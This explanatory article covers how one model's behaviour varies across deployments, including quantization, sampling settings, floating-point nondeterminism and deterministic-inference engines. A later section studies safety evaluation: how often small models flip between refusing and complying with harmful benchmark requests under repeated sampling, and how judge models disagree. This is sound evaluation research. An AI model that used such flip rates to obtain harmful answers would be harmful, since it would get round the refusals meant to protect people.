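# How AI behaviour differs between deployments of the same model

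## What can differ between two deployments of the same model?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training and save to a file. Each trained model has a name, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or gpt-oss-120b. Most users send requests over the internet to a company that has loaded the weights onto its servers. That company may be the developer or another firm. OpenAI's models, for example, have been available on Amazon's Bedrock service since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download, so many unrelated hosts can offer a model under the same name at the same time.

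Testers usually report their results under the model's name. To measure how safe a model is, they may send it a few hundred harmful requests and publish the refusal rate. But they tested one deployment on one day, and a customer elsewhere may be using a different deployment.

A *checkpoint* is the set of trained weights a developer saves at the end of a training run. A *build* is one version of those weights, such as the original file with 16 bits per number or a compressed copy with four. (Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, instead counts a compressed copy as a separate checkpoint.) A *deployment* is a checkpoint as someone serves it, with its number format, software, hardware, settings and system prompt. The *serving configuration* is everything in a deployment except the weights and the system prompt. An *endpoint* is the address at which one provider serves one named model.

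The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis fully documents one deployment in its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. It served DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four NVIDIA GB200 chips, using version 0.31.0 of the serving software vLLM and revision 1bae0e1 of the published weights. It capped the combined length of prompt and reply at 458,752 tokens and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 1.0. The company uses this installation as a *reference deployment*, meaning one with known, recorded settings against which it compares the endpoints of commercial hosts.

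### The path of one request

A provider has to match the model name in each request to a checkpoint. Some names always refer to the same one. Anthropic, for example, commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to keeping the weights behind an identifier such as claude-opus-5 unchanged. Other names can be moved to new checkpoints. OpenAI put new snapshots behind the name chat-latest on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, so a customer who requested that name all summer used several models. With a routing service, the host can vary too. OpenRouter, which Higton, Tucker and Barrie study in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, forwards requests to different hosting companies through a single interface.

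A new checkpoint can differ from the old one even if the developer trained both with the same data and method. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the data. A number called the *training seed* determines these choices, so a run with a different seed produces different weights.

The service next adds text around the question. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that an application's developer or the customer places before the conversation, for example to give the model a role or rule out a subject. People who use the application normally do not see it. Even testers have no standard system prompt. Epoch AI, a research group, compared four public programs that give models the same science exam. Two send no system prompt, one sends a prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant, and one chooses the prompt according to the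 model.

A chat template then joins the system prompt, any earlier turns and the question into a single string, with markers that show where each part begins. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, say that serving programs differ in how they render this template. Some differences are hard to notice. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, inserts a start-of-text marker before the prompt even when the user tells it to pass the text through unchanged.

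The string now goes to a tokenizer, which cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. In an example from OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, "ChatGPT is great!" becomes six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". The tokenizer comes with the model, but some serving programs use their own version, and if it cuts the text differently, the model receives different input.

The weights turn the tokens into *logits*, one score for every token that could come next. The software that carries out this calculation is the inference engine. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines and hosted platforms in January 2026. Several things can shift the scores at this point:

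- The host may have changed the build by *quantization*, which means storing weights, or the intermediate results of the calculation, with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at four, so it needs fewer chips and costs less to run. Every weight moves a little in the rounding. Some developers quantize before release, as OpenAI did with most of gpt-oss-120b, and then the official file is already a low-bit one.
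- Engines and chips add up long columns of numbers in different orders and round along the way. An engine also handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, list the size of the batch among the settings that can change a reply.

Providers change the software that runs a model without changing its weights. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had optimized the software behind GPT-5.2, making the model about 40% faster with the same weights. A provider may also use more than one kind of machine. When customers complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same frozen file. Simon Willison reproduced the remark on his blog. Customers can now also use Claude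 models through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud.

The engine then has to choose a token. It turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the *temperature*. Suppose that only two openings are in the running, "Sorry" with a logit of 2 and "Sure" with a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 88%. At 0.5 it has 98%, and at 2 it has 73%. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so engines treat it as an instruction to take the top-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. The same weights can thus begin a refusal more or less often depending on one setting. If the customer leaves the setting out, a default applies, and defaults vary: the four exam programs that Epoch AI compared use 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

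Other settings also affect how the next token is chosen. A top-k setting drops all but the k most probable tokens, and a top-p setting keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. OpenAI's version subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token already used, plus a further amount for each use. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama applies its own repetition penalty unless the user switches it off.

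At any temperature above zero, the engine draws the token at random according to these probabilities. The *sampling seed* is the number that fixes the draws. In principle, the same request with the same seed gives the same reply, but hosts don't guarantee this. OpenAI describes the result as "(mostly) deterministic" and returns a code, the system fingerprint, which changes when the company alters its systems, as it expects to do a few times a year. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that replies often vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in its older interface and does not offer it in the newer one.

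The engine appends the chosen token to the text, then computes the logits for the next token. A 500-token reply takes 500 rounds. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so one different token near the start can turn a refusal into an answer.

The loop ends when the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. Verma stresses that this limit is a setting of the software, not the model. If it is too low, the reply stops before the answer and a scoring program may record a failure. Some providers also run safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or replies, so a refusal may come from a classifier rather than the main model. Anthropic lists these classifiers, the request router and the sampling logic among the parts that can change while the model identifier and weights stay the same.

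In a test, a person or model called the *judge* labels each reply, for example as refusing or complying. The judge is not part of the deployment, but two testers with different judges can report different refusal rates for identical replies.

### A model name as an incomplete address

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) formally define the difference between a model's name and the service a customer uses. They studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, when 24 of the 29 providers in their sample offered at least one DeepSeek model. They call what a customer uses a "service object".

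S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t).

The symbols mean the following:

- v is the model variant, or the label of the checkpoint.
- p is the provider.
- π is the protocol surface: the request formats that the endpoint accepts and the form in which it answers.
- W is the effective context policy, which settles how much text the endpoint can take in.
- C is the price schedule.
- L is the distribution of latency and throughput, that is, how long the first token takes and how fast the rest follow.
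- R is reliability, including whether a customer's software can recognize an error and recover from it.
- t is the time of measurement.

A model name specifies v but not the other seven variables. Two services with the same v but a different p, or with the same v and p but a different t, count as different under this definition and may not behave alike.

Even v can be imprecise. Li and colleagues separate claims about a checkpoint, which need evidence about the exact weights, from claims about a named variant and claims about a whole family. Their own family label "DeepSeek-V3/R1" covers four releases. They also note that a provider may keep a model's name while quantizing the model, fine-tuning it (training it further), watermarking its output, adding safety layers, rewriting prompts, changing the default settings or passing requests to a related variant. The tuple has no symbols for most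 of these changes. Li and colleagues designed it to compare services on price, speed and compatibility. For a question such as whether a deployment refuses dangerous requests, price hardly matters, but the number format and system prompt may matter a good deal. The definition shows that a name is not enough to identify a deployment, but a safety tester would need more fields.

### Different draws and different distributions

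Engines draw tokens at random, so a deployment has a probability distribution over possible replies to a given prompt. When two endpoints answer the same prompt differently, the replies may be two draws from the same distribution, or the endpoints may have different distributions.

If two endpoints each refuse a harmful prompt 90% of the time, someone who sends it once to each will see one refuse and the other comply in 18% of trials (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). This disagreement is no evidence that the endpoints differ, since sending the prompt twice to either one would give mixed results just as often.

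Suppose the first endpoint refuses 90% of the time and the second only 80%. A single pair of replies then disagrees in 26% of trials (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), compared with 18% when both endpoints refuse 90% of the time, so an observer can learn very little from one disagreement about whether the refusal rates differ. Over 1,000 requests to each endpoint, random variation averages out and the difference becomes clear. The first endpoint complies about 100 times and the second about 200, so the second gives about twice as many harmful answers.

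Equal rates do not prove equal distributions, however. Two endpoints may each refuse 90 prompts out of 100 and comply with a different ten.

The sampling seed only selects a draw from the distribution of possible outputs, while the checkpoint, build, system prompt, template and temperature shape the distribution itself. Pape and colleagues point out that an engine can also change the distribution by altering the token probabilities, and that repeated runs can measure the scatter within one engine but cannot remove a systematic gap between two.

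A few sources of variation are hard to class as either chance or a difference between deployments. Batching shifts the probabilities slightly from one request to the next as server traffic changes, which looks to a customer like more randomness. Customers of a routing service that sends half of its requests to the 90% endpoint and half to the 80% endpoint see a refusal rate of 85%, which matches neither host's rate and changes whenever the split changes.

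How much of this a user can see depends mostly on how they access the model. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines are both customer and host, and can inspect everything except the training. The table covers the more common case, where a customer uses the model through someone else's endpoint.

| Source of difference | Who controls it | Can the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|
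| Training run and training seed | Developer, chance | No |
| Checkpoint behind the name | Developer, host | Yes with a fixed identifier, often not with a pointer |
| Choice of host | Customer or routing service | Usually, if the reply names the host |
| Build and quantization | Developer, host | Only if the host discloses it |
| Engine and hardware | Host | Rarely; a fingerprint may show that something changed |
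| Other requests in the batch | Host, chance | No |
| System prompt and template | Developer, host, customer | The customer's own text, but not hidden additions |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Customer, or host by default | The values sent, but not always the defaults |
| Random draw of tokens | Chance, or customer where the host accepts a seed | Only as variation between replies |
| Length limits and safety classifiers | Developer, host, customer | In part, for example when a reply breaks off |

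## Why does the same prompt get different answers at temperature zero?

At temperature zero, the engine makes no random draw, so the same weights should give the same reply to the same prompt. In practice they often don't. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. They received 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025).

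The variation comes from rounding in the long sums used to compute each logit. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different logits, and occasionally this changes which token scores highest.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Many models run in BF16, a number format with 16 bits. It stores so few digits that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Anything in between goes to whichever of the two is closer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an earlier version of their paper on numerical nondeterminism, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

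- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 gives 0.0043 + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 starts with 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Then 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027 also rounds down to 1.

In ordinary arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), a property called associativity. Floating-point addition isn't associative because it rounds its results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Keeping more digits makes the problem smaller, but even FP32, a 32-bit format, gives two answers that differ in the last digits when 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 are added in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them up after each of 10,000 shuffles, and got 102 different totals.

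GPU programs usually add in FP32 and round to 16 bits afterwards, which keeps most of the differences small. But a large model does many of these sums in every layer, and each layer uses the rounded results of the previous one.

### Why the order changes from one request to the next

A GPU is a chip with many cores that calculate at the same time. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Kernels divide their work among the cores, and the best division depends on the amount of work.

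*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two cores. If only one request is waiting, the kernel splits the sum between the cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests are waiting, there is enough work to keep both cores busy without splitting sums, so each core takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The first request contains the same four numbers in both cases, but its total may round differently.

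The number of requests in a server's batch can change between one token and the next as new requests join and finished ones leave, so it depends on how busy the service is. A kernel has *batch invariance* if a request's result does not depend on which other requests share the batch or how many there are. Most fast kernels lack it. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, although each was identical every time the test was repeated under the same conditions.

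A server can therefore be deterministic while its customers see random variation. The server would compute the same logits if exactly the same set of requests arrived again, but each customer controls only one of those requests.

Batch size explains the variation better than the timing of GPU cores, which many engineers have blamed, and it predicts the same effect on other processors. If several cores add their results to one shared total, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, and this can change from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab calls this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis and quotes a passage by Yuan and colleagues as an example. Rounding does make the total depend on the order of addition, and some GPU programs do behave this way. However, when the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got identical bits every time. Kernel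 developers can split a sum among cores and still combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed, so the calculations between prompt and logits rarely depend on which core finishes first.

Pape and colleagues did find a race in one inference engine, LMDeploy. When two tokens have exactly the same logit, LMDeploy's choice depends on the timing of the cores running it, whereas the reference software always picks the token with the lower number. Removing the race changed one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, by 3.54 points, or seven of its 198 questions.

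Besides batch size, the way a server processes a prompt can also change the order of addition. An engine may split a long prompt into chunks, and it may reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words (prefix caching). Pape and colleagues sent requests one at a time, at temperature zero, and repeated each test twelve times. The reference software gave the same GPQA score every time. With vLLM, the score of Qwen3 Thinking 30B averaged 69.3%, with a spread of 2.6 points that a changing batch size cannot explain. Prefix caching, which vLLM turns on by default, may be part of the reason.

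### From a rounding error to a different reply

Small changes in the logits usually have no effect at temperature zero, because the top token stays on top. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at the point where two runs of the same model on the same question part ways:

| Token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
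| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The first run continues with "know" and the second with "have". A lead of almost six percentage points corresponds to a gap of only 0.125 between the two logits, by the softmax formula in the previous section. A rounding error can erase this gap because it is a single BF16 step for numbers between 16 and 32.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much the probabilities themselves vary. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion weights on three NVIDIA chips and one from Huawei. They batched each test question with randomly chosen others and repeated every setting 50 times. For about 90% of the token probabilities they recorded, the highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01%. For about 1%, the gap reached 5%. The 90% figure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because most of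 the recorded tokens had almost no chance of being chosen. Probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 varied much more than those near 0 or 1.

The softmax formula accounts for this pattern. Fu and colleagues found that logits vary by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. If a logit rises by a small amount δ, the token's probability p rises by about p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.1, a token at 50% gains 2.5 percentage points, but a token at 99% gains only 0.1 points. The results were similar across chips and models, and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion weights varied by about the same amount. A model's sensitivity to rounding may therefore depend mainly on how often its top two tokens are almost equally likely and on how long its replies are. At temperatures above zero, the noise also slightly changes the odds of every draw.

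Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. In the Feynman experiment, all 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct. The larger group must have split again later, because there were 80 different replies in total.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, observed the same process under more ordinary traffic. They sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that requests shared batches. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and most had almost no further run of matching tokens after it.

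Rounding differences are more likely to change a long reply than a short one. If each token had a 0.1% chance of flipping, a 500-token reply would change 39% of the time and a 10,000-token reply almost always. Reasoning models are therefore more affected, because they write out long chains of thought before answering.

### How much test scores move

Yuan and colleagues tested how much these effects change a model's results. They ran four models, two of them reasoning models, at temperature zero in twelve configurations combining two types of NVIDIA GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems.

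| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three questions. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's score varied by about one point. The replies changed far more than the scores. In BF16, over 90% of the model's MATH500 replies differed between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME'24, the length of its reply to a given question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

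The near-zero FP32 columns are strong evidence that rounding causes the variation, since Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware and batch sizes in the same way for both formats. It is less clear which configurations cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with small batches, while Fu and colleagues found that they varied more with large ones. The first study compared different hardware set-ups, whereas the second varied the other prompts in the batch on a single GPU.

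Averaging over several replies makes the results vary much less. Yuan and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7. With 16 replies per AIME'24 question, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. With 64 replies, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points. It was higher in FP32, at 0.7 points, so with 64 replies ordinary sampling noise probably had a larger effect than rounding.

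Switching engines can have a larger effect. Pape and colleagues compared five engines against Hugging Face's transformers library, using five models with 4 to 30 billion weights. They kept the weights and GPU the same and set the temperature to zero. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama.

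Most of this gap comes from the extra start marker and the repetition penalty that Ollama adds by default, not from rounding. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. LMDeploy also added a start marker, and removing it raised the score from 73.5% to 78.2%. The other three engines were already within a quarter of a point of the reference. On this test, the engines' different arithmetic barely changed the score once they received the same input.

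On GPQA the engines differed more, by 3.5 to 8.6 points depending on the model, and some of those gaps remained when hidden defaults played no part. Turning off prefix caching in Ollama, for example, raised one model's score by 3.5 points. But GPQA has only 198 questions, and no single optimization consistently raised or lowered scores. Pape and colleagues also compared the calculations layer by layer and found that small differences accumulated across layers, with no single layer responsible. The engine can also affect safety tests. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, one model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 points between engines.

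### How engines can make replies repeatable

Using FP32 throughout makes replies almost repeatable, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of replies differed between configurations.

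Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the order of addition by writing batch-invariant kernels for the three operations that involve long sums: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical, but generation was slower. On one GPU with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel.

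Two widely used engines have since adopted the idea. vLLM offers a batch-invariant mode, and its *Batch Invariance* lists support for certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode in SGLang. In one of LMSYS's tests, 50 trials at normal settings produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

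These modes are slow because a fixed order of addition cannot be efficient for every batch. Never splitting a sum leaves cores idle when there are few requests, and always splitting it adds unnecessary work when there are many. Zhao and colleagues measured 19.4 milliseconds for one token-generation step with 32 requests in standard vLLM, and 88.4 milliseconds in its batch-invariant mode. Several research groups have looked for faster methods.

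LLM-42, the system by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with the normal fast kernels and checks them afterwards. Every 32 to 64 tokens, it reprocesses the new tokens in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and regenerates the rest. In the workload with the most mismatches, this meant recomputing 11% of the tokens. Customers can choose which requests need determinism, and LLM-42 checks only those. SGLang's deterministic mode, by contrast, slows down the whole batch. When one of eleven requests needed a repeatable reply, SGLang's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 produced 911.

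CORUN, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size constant. Most standard kernels give a request the same result in any position in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CORUN therefore processes each prompt alone and then generates replies in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. This works well for large jobs such as benchmarks. When only a few requests are active, CORUN wastes most of its computation on dummy tokens and can become slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

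None of these methods makes results independent of the number of GPUs. Large models often need several, and with tensor parallelism each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. The GPUs then add up their partial results, so using four GPUs instead of two also changes the order of addition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran Qwen3-8B on AIME'24 with a fixed seed in twelve combinations of GPU count and batch size. With standard kernels, every combination gave a different output. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.9 different outputs per question. The group's own kernels reduced it to one by adding the numbers in pairs, in a tree order that stays the same however many GPUs share the work.

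Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Engines lose this property when they switch kernels or kernel settings as the batch changes. Detent holds constant only the few batch-dependent values that affect this choice.

The table lists each system's overhead. Each group tested its own system on models and hardware it chose, so the figures cannot be used to rank the systems.

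| Method | Measured by | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | LMSYS | Runs take 34% longer on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | 24–36% fewer tokens per second on large jobs |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |
| CORUN | Zhao and colleagues | 15–324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
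| Tree-based kernels | Zhang and colleagues | Replies take 22–63% longer |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | 1.04–1.17 times the normal time per token, against 1.67–10.3 times for the engines' own modes |

Engineers have also disagreed about what counts as deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a strict definition in *Vosti*. If the weights, configuration, prompt and sampling seed are the same, the logits at every position of the reply must match bit for bit, whatever else the server is doing. In September 2026 they reported testing vLLM and SGLang against this standard while varying the batch, the size of the prompt chunks and the use of stored results. They also compared logits computed while generating a reply with those computed by reading the same text back in as a prompt.

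Three of the four deterministic configurations passed every test with Llama-3.1-8B, but all four failed in every category with Google's Gemma3-4B. On Gemma, vLLM's batch-invariant mode with its FlashAttention 3 kernel gave matching results in 193 of 296 batch comparisons and in none of the 90 chunk-size comparisons. Some of the mismatches occur because some Gemma layers use only a limited window of recent tokens, and the kernel's handling of this window depends partly on the longest text in the batch.

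A mismatch in this test may not change the reply a customer sees, because Qin and colleagues compared every bit of every logit, and most small differences leave the top token in place. LMSYS counted different outputs instead and found no variation with an SGLang configuration. The same kind of configuration matched in only 3 of 384 of the Vosti group's comparisons between generating and reading. Still, the results show that a deterministic mode tested on one model may not be deterministic on another.

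Vosti is also the name of the group's own engine, which fixes the choice of kernels in advance. Qin and colleagues used proof-checking software to verify that batching and stored results cannot change its logits, and the engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. The proof relies on some unverified components, such as the compiler, and covers a single GPU with fixed software. It also doesn't show that the logits are correct, since, as Qin and colleagues note, an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic too.

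### The dispute over whether determinism is desirable

Developers want identical bits mainly for debugging and for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and developers adjust its weights based on how good the replies are. Usually one program generates the replies and another computes the adjustments. If the two programs round differently, they assign different probabilities to the same reply, and training can become unstable. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on GSM8K, it ended up solving 60% of the problems with ordinary kernels and 73% with their own kernels, which made both programs compute identical probabilities.

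In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) oppose making determinism the standard for deploying and evaluating models. They argue that a single fixed reply hides the other replies the model could give, which may be the most important ones for safety. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time at its usual temperature, a test at temperature zero may show a refusal however often the tester repeats it. Customers using the usual temperature will still sometimes receive the harmful answer.

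They support the argument with an experiment on 17 models and four language-understanding tasks. They reworded the questions and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. Claude kept 79–82% with one reply at temperature zero and 85–91% with the majority answer from ten replies at temperature 0.7. But a majority vote over ten replies should be steadier than a single reply anyway. The experiment shows the value of drawing several replies, but it does not test whether batch-invariant kernels do any harm.

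Serving can be deterministic at temperatures above zero. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a sampling seed with each request. According to LMSYS, the engine uses the seed to generate a random number for each possible token, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers are Gumbel noise, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. A tester can send the same prompt with seeds 1 to 100, get 100 independent draws from the distribution and later reproduce any of them, including a harmful reply that appeared only once.

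The seed alone would not make replies repeatable, because on a normal server the logits still change with the batch. Kernels that always compute the same logits remove this rounding noise, so the seed works reliably and replies can still vary. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging, regression tests and reinforcement learning. Their objection applies to any safety test that draws only one reply per prompt, whether or not the engine is deterministic.

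## How often does random sampling change a model's safety decision?

Random sampling can make a model refuse a harmful request once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this happens in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and ran each one 20 times on each model, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. This produced 70,080 replies. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

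Larsen summarizes the 20 labels for a prompt in a *Safety Stability Index* (SSI), the share of replies that have the most common label:

SSI = max(refusals, partial answers, full answers) / 20

One request for copyrighted content got two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full answers, so its SSI is 11/20, or 0.55. A prompt that always gets the same label scores 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8, which means that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agree. The index measures only consistency, so a prompt with 20 harmful answers gets the same score as one with 20 refusals.

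### Flip rates in small models

Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once in 20 runs. The last four columns of the table count only the five runs at a single temperature.

| Model | All 20 runs | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
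| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |

A flip rate depends on the number of runs as well as the model. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, five runs have a 23% chance of including at least one compliant reply, and 20 runs have a 64% chance. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare.

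Many of the flips are between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. So about one prompt in nine got full compliance in some runs but not in others.

Copyright requests were the least stable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking requests and none of 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen thinks this is because safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while it is less obvious whether reproducing a copyrighted text does harm. A test set without copyright requests would probably have far fewer unstable prompts.

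More flips do not always mean more harmful replies. Most of the models Larsen tested flipped most often at temperature 1.0, but the models also complied least often at that temperature, perhaps because their replies became less coherent. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sampled 100 replies to each prompt and found that the failure rate rose slightly, from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0.

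Flips can also cancel out. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded harmful requests, repeated its tests of each model four to eight times at temperature zero. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the labels flipped, but about as many flipped one way as the other, and the study's overall measures moved by at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester can therefore tolerate a good deal of flipping when measuring an average, but not when trying to learn whether a model will refuse one particular request.

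Larsen also calculated how well a single reply represents the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, one randomly chosen reply had the same label as the majority of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts. A majority of three replies matched for 95.1%, and a majority of ten for 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed, one reply matched the majority of the five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature zero but only 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures. These figures overstate how reliable small samples are, because a majority label hides rare failures. A prompt that gets 17 refusals and three harmful answers counts as a refusal, and a single reply that refuses counts as correct.

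### Flips that come from the judge

Some flips happen because the judge gives different labels to similar or even identical replies. Larsen used two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both labelled about 35,000 replies from two of the models. They agreed on 89.1%.

This sounds high, but most of the replies were refusals, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

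κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Llama labelled 87% of the replies as refusals and Haiku 80%. Given these and the other label frequencies, the two models would agree on 71.2% of replies by chance, so κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The choice of judge also affects the main result. Haiku classified 2,915 replies as fully compliant, about one and a half times as many as Llama did (1,955) on the same text. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate is 27.3% with Haiku as judge and 32% with Llama as judge.

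A judge can also label identical replies differently. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the prompts, but Haiku gave mixed labels for nine of them. Haiku alone caused these nine flips, because Larsen ran it at its default temperature of 1.0. Qwen had 81 flips at temperature zero. If Haiku were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81, but Larsen's data establish only the nine. The other 72 could come from Haiku or from the rounding effects described in the previous section. For Llama 3.1 8B, Haiku gave mixed labels in only one of 643 such cases, so a judge's error rate on one model doesn't reliably predict its error rate on another.

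### Run-to-run variation in attack success

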